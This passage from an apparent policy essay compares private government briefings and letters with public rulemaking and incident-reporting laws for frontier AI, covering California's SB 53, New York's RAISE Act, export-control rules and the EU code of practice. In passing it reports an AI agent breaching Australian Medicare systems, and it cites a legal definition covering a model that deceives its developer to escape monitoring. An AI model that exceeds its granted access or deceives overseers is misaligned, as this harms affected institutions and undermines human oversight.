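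People outside a private briefing can't easily tell who else should have been included. Anthropic chose which officials to tell about Mythos Preview, and those officials had some say in who heard next. This may have been sensible for the most dangerous details, but it also left CISA waiting for a tool that other parts of the government were already using. Countries without a close relationship with a developer are in an even weaker position, because the companies with the strongest models are mostly American and a foreign government may have nothing to offer them in return.

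### Would companies report less?

Companies and officials can argue that formal duties would make reporting slower and less candid. A private call can happen within minutes, before lawyers have reviewed every sentence. A company that expects its report to appear in the press, or to lead to a prosecution, has reason to say as little as it can. Other developers will have noticed that Australia announced an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the law soon after the company came forward. The proposed offense of failing to prevent an incident could make companies more afraid to report, depending on how the legislation treats those that report themselves.

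In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so even a strict deadline would have affected only the last 29 days. OpenAI found the breach because it chose to search old records. If each discovery brings a deadline and a possible fine, a company may search less.

Confidentiality can deal with part of this problem. American aviation has long combined mandatory accident reports with a separate NASA program in which pilots report mistakes confidentially and usually avoid a penalty if they do so promptly. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient with companies that report what they find and penalize those that conceal it. It could also require a brief notice within days and a full analysis later.

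The evidence that companies would report incidents freely without a duty to do so is weak. OpenAI had no specific duty to report its agent's conduct to Australia, and it waited four weeks after learning of the conduct to do so. Even when promised secrecy, companies have reasons to stay silent, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk of losing government customers.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

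California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach more closely but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

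| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering an incident | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report from the new office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

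In California, a developer that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, and the state's attorney general must go to court to collect the fines.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers injury or death that results from theft of a model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

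On the public facts, the Medicare breach fits none of these. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report even to California, and it creates no duty to warn a foreign government whose systems a model has entered. The New York law was not yet in force, and it probably would not have covered the breach anyway. Australia's third recommendation is broader because it mentions misaligned behavior and cyber incidents without requiring injuries.

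California's law also falls short in two areas where private briefings are weak. A developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it but does not have to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain them the way Payman obtained the Australian emails, though state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Still, the law creates a record, and a developer that conceals an incident risks a fine.

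Little is publicly known about how California's SB 53 has worked. No developer appears to have announced filing an incident report, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The best-known complaint concerned a different part of the law, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and no fine is publicly known. In New York, enforcement cannot begin before January, but the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

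## Faster procedures that stay public

Ordinary rulemaking is slow, but agencies also have quick ways to make binding rules that the public can read. Defenders of letters and briefings often argue that formal procedure cannot keep up with AI, and even researchers who want binding limits on dangerous models share this worry. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that administrative procedure "may prove too burdensome for fast-paced AI regulation". They expect the constraints on rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to requiring government approval before models are released.

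### How long rules take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) follows 16 major or otherwise significant rules from the start of work to the final text. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. At the average pace, an agency that began such a rule when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would finish around the end of 2026.

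GAO picked the rules at random from eight offices in four agencies, and warned that they do not represent all rules. Towns (2009), the chairman of the House committee that requested the study, noted in a letter that the SEC averaged about one year per rule, the EPA five and a half and the FDA seven. The White House reviews the EPA's and FDA's rules but not the SEC's, which may explain part of the gap, but four rules from each agency are too few to tell.

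Studies that covered more rules found shorter times. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* used more than 20 years of federal data and put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports a median of 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. OSHA finished only four rules in the period Cato examined, and they took a decade on average. The EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years. A few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median, which helps explain the gap between the two studies' overall figures.

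A year or more is too long to wait when someone finds a dangerous fault in a model that is already on sale, but it is less of a problem for lasting rules, such as who may audit a developer.

### Rules that take effect at once

An agency can also issue an interim final rule without proposing it first. The rule is binding once it takes effect, while the agency collects public comments and decides whether to change it. Unless Congress has exempted the subject, the agency normally needs good cause to skip the proposal, which means finding that consulting people beforehand would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Major rules normally wait 60 days so that Congress can consider them, but good cause removes that delay too (GAO, 2026).

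Agencies use this procedure regularly. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies published without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them (71%). They asked for comments on 99% of the 116 and received some on 94%. GAO did not assess whether the claims of good cause were justified.

Courts review agencies' reasons for using faster procedures, and they can do so quickly. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim final rule that let manufacturers pay a penalty to sell engines that broke a pollution limit. Only one company, Navistar, needed this. Its rivals sued, and in June the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Mack Trucks v. EPA*, finding that one manufacturer's trouble with its own choice of technology was not an emergency. The rivals could read the rule and the EPA's reasons, but a company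 may not know that a competitor has received a private letter.

Officials can also publish their work without slowing down when they are not writing a rule. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to write the framework for reviewing models, and they finished in 59. They could have published the unclassified parts that day and requested comments without delaying the framework.

### The chip rule of November 2026

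In November, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used an interim final rule to address a problem much like the one in June. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips were renting them over the internet in data centers abroad. The rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

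| | June letter on AI models | November rule on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Private letter, June 12 | Public filing November 16, publication November 19 |
| Start | Immediately | November 19, with 90 days for data centers already serving these customers to get a license |
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Anyone supplying the chips |
| Comments | None | Until January 19, 2027 |
| End | "Until further notice"; withdrawn by another letter on June 30 | No end date; BIS must publish any change to the text |

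The rule could take effect three days after BIS filed it, so it was hardly slower than a letter once officials had a text. It also has a more conventional legal basis. BIS has long controlled chip shipments and could attach a condition to them without deciding that renting out computing power is itself an export, whereas the June letter had to treat the use of a model as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's older position on remote computing without entirely overturning it.

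Writing the text took far longer. BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would stop enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal repeal came 18 months later, as part of the November rule. The informal announcement saved time at first but caused confusion for a year. Exporters asked whether a 2023 license requirement still applied, because the abandoned rule had moved it to a different section, and BIS had to clarify that it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

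The public also had less influence than the comment period suggests. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which they did before the public could comment. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from the usual procedures, so BIS did not have to invite comments, and opponents cannot ask a judge to strike the rule down as arbitrary.

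Interim rules may also stay interim for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued one on advanced chips in October 2022, then revised it a year later through another, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule was a third. The public could comment on each rule after it was issued, but not on a proposed version beforehand.

Mayer Brown suggests a public alternative to the June letter for controlling the models themselves. Export regulations include a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has decided where they belong on its list. BIS used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyzes satellite images. The listing took effect on the day it was published, BIS asked for comments, and the listing would expire after a year unless officials renewed it. With a similar listing in June, every developer could have learned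 which abilities concerned the government.

BIS might not have been able to describe those abilities precisely within a few hours, and a listing would not have settled whether using a model counts as exporting it. But officials could have sent the letter on Friday evening and published a general control weeks later. Instead, the November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, without replacing it.

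### A voluntary code backed by a statute

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details one way to meet these duties.

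Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The European Commission invited anyone with an interest to apply, and about 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. Work began on September 30, 2024. The experts published three drafts, and the final text appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Still, outsiders could read and criticize every draft, while in the United States only selected companies saw the federal review framework.

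The code took a little over nine months, but the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. The drafters could work quickly partly because legislators had already decided who had to comply and what the penalties would be.

A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

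The Commission's warning resembles OSHA's threat to inspect employers that stayed out of its cooperative program. The main difference is that OSHA wanted safety measures that no law required, whereas European officials would be asking about duties that bind every developer. That difference is smaller if Meta is right that the code requires more than the Act.

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test models, and require a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

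It is unclear whether the AI Office has used these powers against any developer. A fine in the first four months would have been surprising, since the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. Outsiders may learn little about routine enforcement, because developers send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only when doing so would help reduce risks.

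### Is a threat better than a rule?

Some scholars, including the law professor Tim Wu in *Agency Threats* (2011), think informal pressure can be better than a rule, not merely faster. Wu used "threats" to mean warning letters, official statements, private meetings and other ways of telling companies what an agency may do if they continue. He argued that threats suit rapidly changing industries, where the facts are still unclear. An agency that writes a rule too early may get it wrong and find it hard to undo, but it can drop a warning much more easily. Wu preferred formal rules for mature industries.

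Frontier AI fits his description, and the June controls had the flexibility he valued, since the Commerce Department dropped them after eighteen days.

Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law: An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2014) that threats let an agency escape the procedures and judicial review that restrain its power. A company that depends on the agency will usually comply, so no judge decides whether the agency could have carried out the threat. Uncertainty can also count against Wu's position, because an agency that knows too little to write a good rule may also threaten the wrong company or demand the wrong remedy. Anthropic and the government still disagree about how serious the bypass of Fable 5 was, and nobody independent has publicly compared their evidence.

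Wu's argument is a much stronger case for provisional action than for secrecy. An interim rule with an expiry date is also easy to abandon, and critics can correct its factual mistakes. The one advantage a private call still has is that officials can hear the company's side before they commit to anything.

*Regulation by Deal* (2009), by Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, covers a faster emergency, the 2008 financial crisis. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve negotiated with one firm at a time. They supported JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns, let Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. Davidoff and Zaring argue that officials used deals to get around limits on their authority, though the law still influenced what they could do.

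AIG never sued over its rescue, but Starr, a large shareholder, did in 2011. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares in AIG, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. In 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. An AI company's customers are even further removed from its deals with the government than its shareholders are.

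Congress made later deals in the 2008 financial crisis more visible. Its rescue law that October required the Treasury to publish a description and the price of any asset it bought under the law within two business days of the purchase. But Congress asks only for reports to its own committees on interim controls on emerging technology.

### Repairing informal agreements

A similar deadline could require officials to publish letters and agreements with AI companies within days, blacking out only the parts that could cause harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) already requires something similar of commenters, who must also file a public version of any comments containing confidential business information and cite the legal authority for keeping that information secret. The June 12 letter would have needed few redactions.

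A duty to publish letters might encourage officials to make requests by phone instead. Parrillo saw a similar danger in strict court review of guidance. The duty would therefore work better if it also required publishing a short note about any request that led a company to delay or limit a release, such as the government's request about GPT-5.6.

Temporary measures can last because nobody has to reconsider them, and expiry dates would address that problem. For example, BIS suspended parts of an export rule from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Because the dates were published, exporters knew when the suspension would end unless BIS acted again. A 30-day expiry date would not have shortened the June controls, but the department could have set an end date for its right to restore them. Officials may renew measures out of habit, so each renewal should require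 fresh reasons.

Giving reasons matters most when officials withdraw a permission that people have relied on, as PredictIt's traders had. It would also have helped OpenAI and Google when the Commerce Department lifted the June controls. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had named the safeguards that satisfied him, without describing how to defeat them, the companies would have known what to build. Written reasons make it easier to sue, which may be why officials avoid them, but a court hearing a challenge will want reasons anyway.

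When consulting the public on a draft first is not feasible or appropriate, the FDA can put guidance into effect at once, invite comments and revise the text later. It often used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Comments made after a policy is issued can still change it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies often amended or completed rules in response to such comments, but it also urged agencies to do more to respond. By the time people comment, companies may already have paid to comply. If a policy lapsed unless the agency answered the main comments, officials would have a reason to read them.

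None of this helps a customer or small developer who discovers a problem after the comment period. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, from the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech, complains that the June 30 letter guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal, and that customers whose businesses had suffered had no say. A right to petition would let customers and small developers ask the agency to change or end a measure. The Administrative Procedure Act already gives interested people this right for rules, and an agency that refuses a petition must normally explain why. The FDA lets people suggest changes to guidance at any time.

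A petition can take a long time to succeed. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that the agency had not justified its refusal. The government would need a deadline for answering petitions about AI, perhaps 30 days. The exemption for export controls also removes the right to petition, so Congress would have to amend the statute to guarantee that right for measures like the June letter. BIS could accept such petitions without waiting for Congress.
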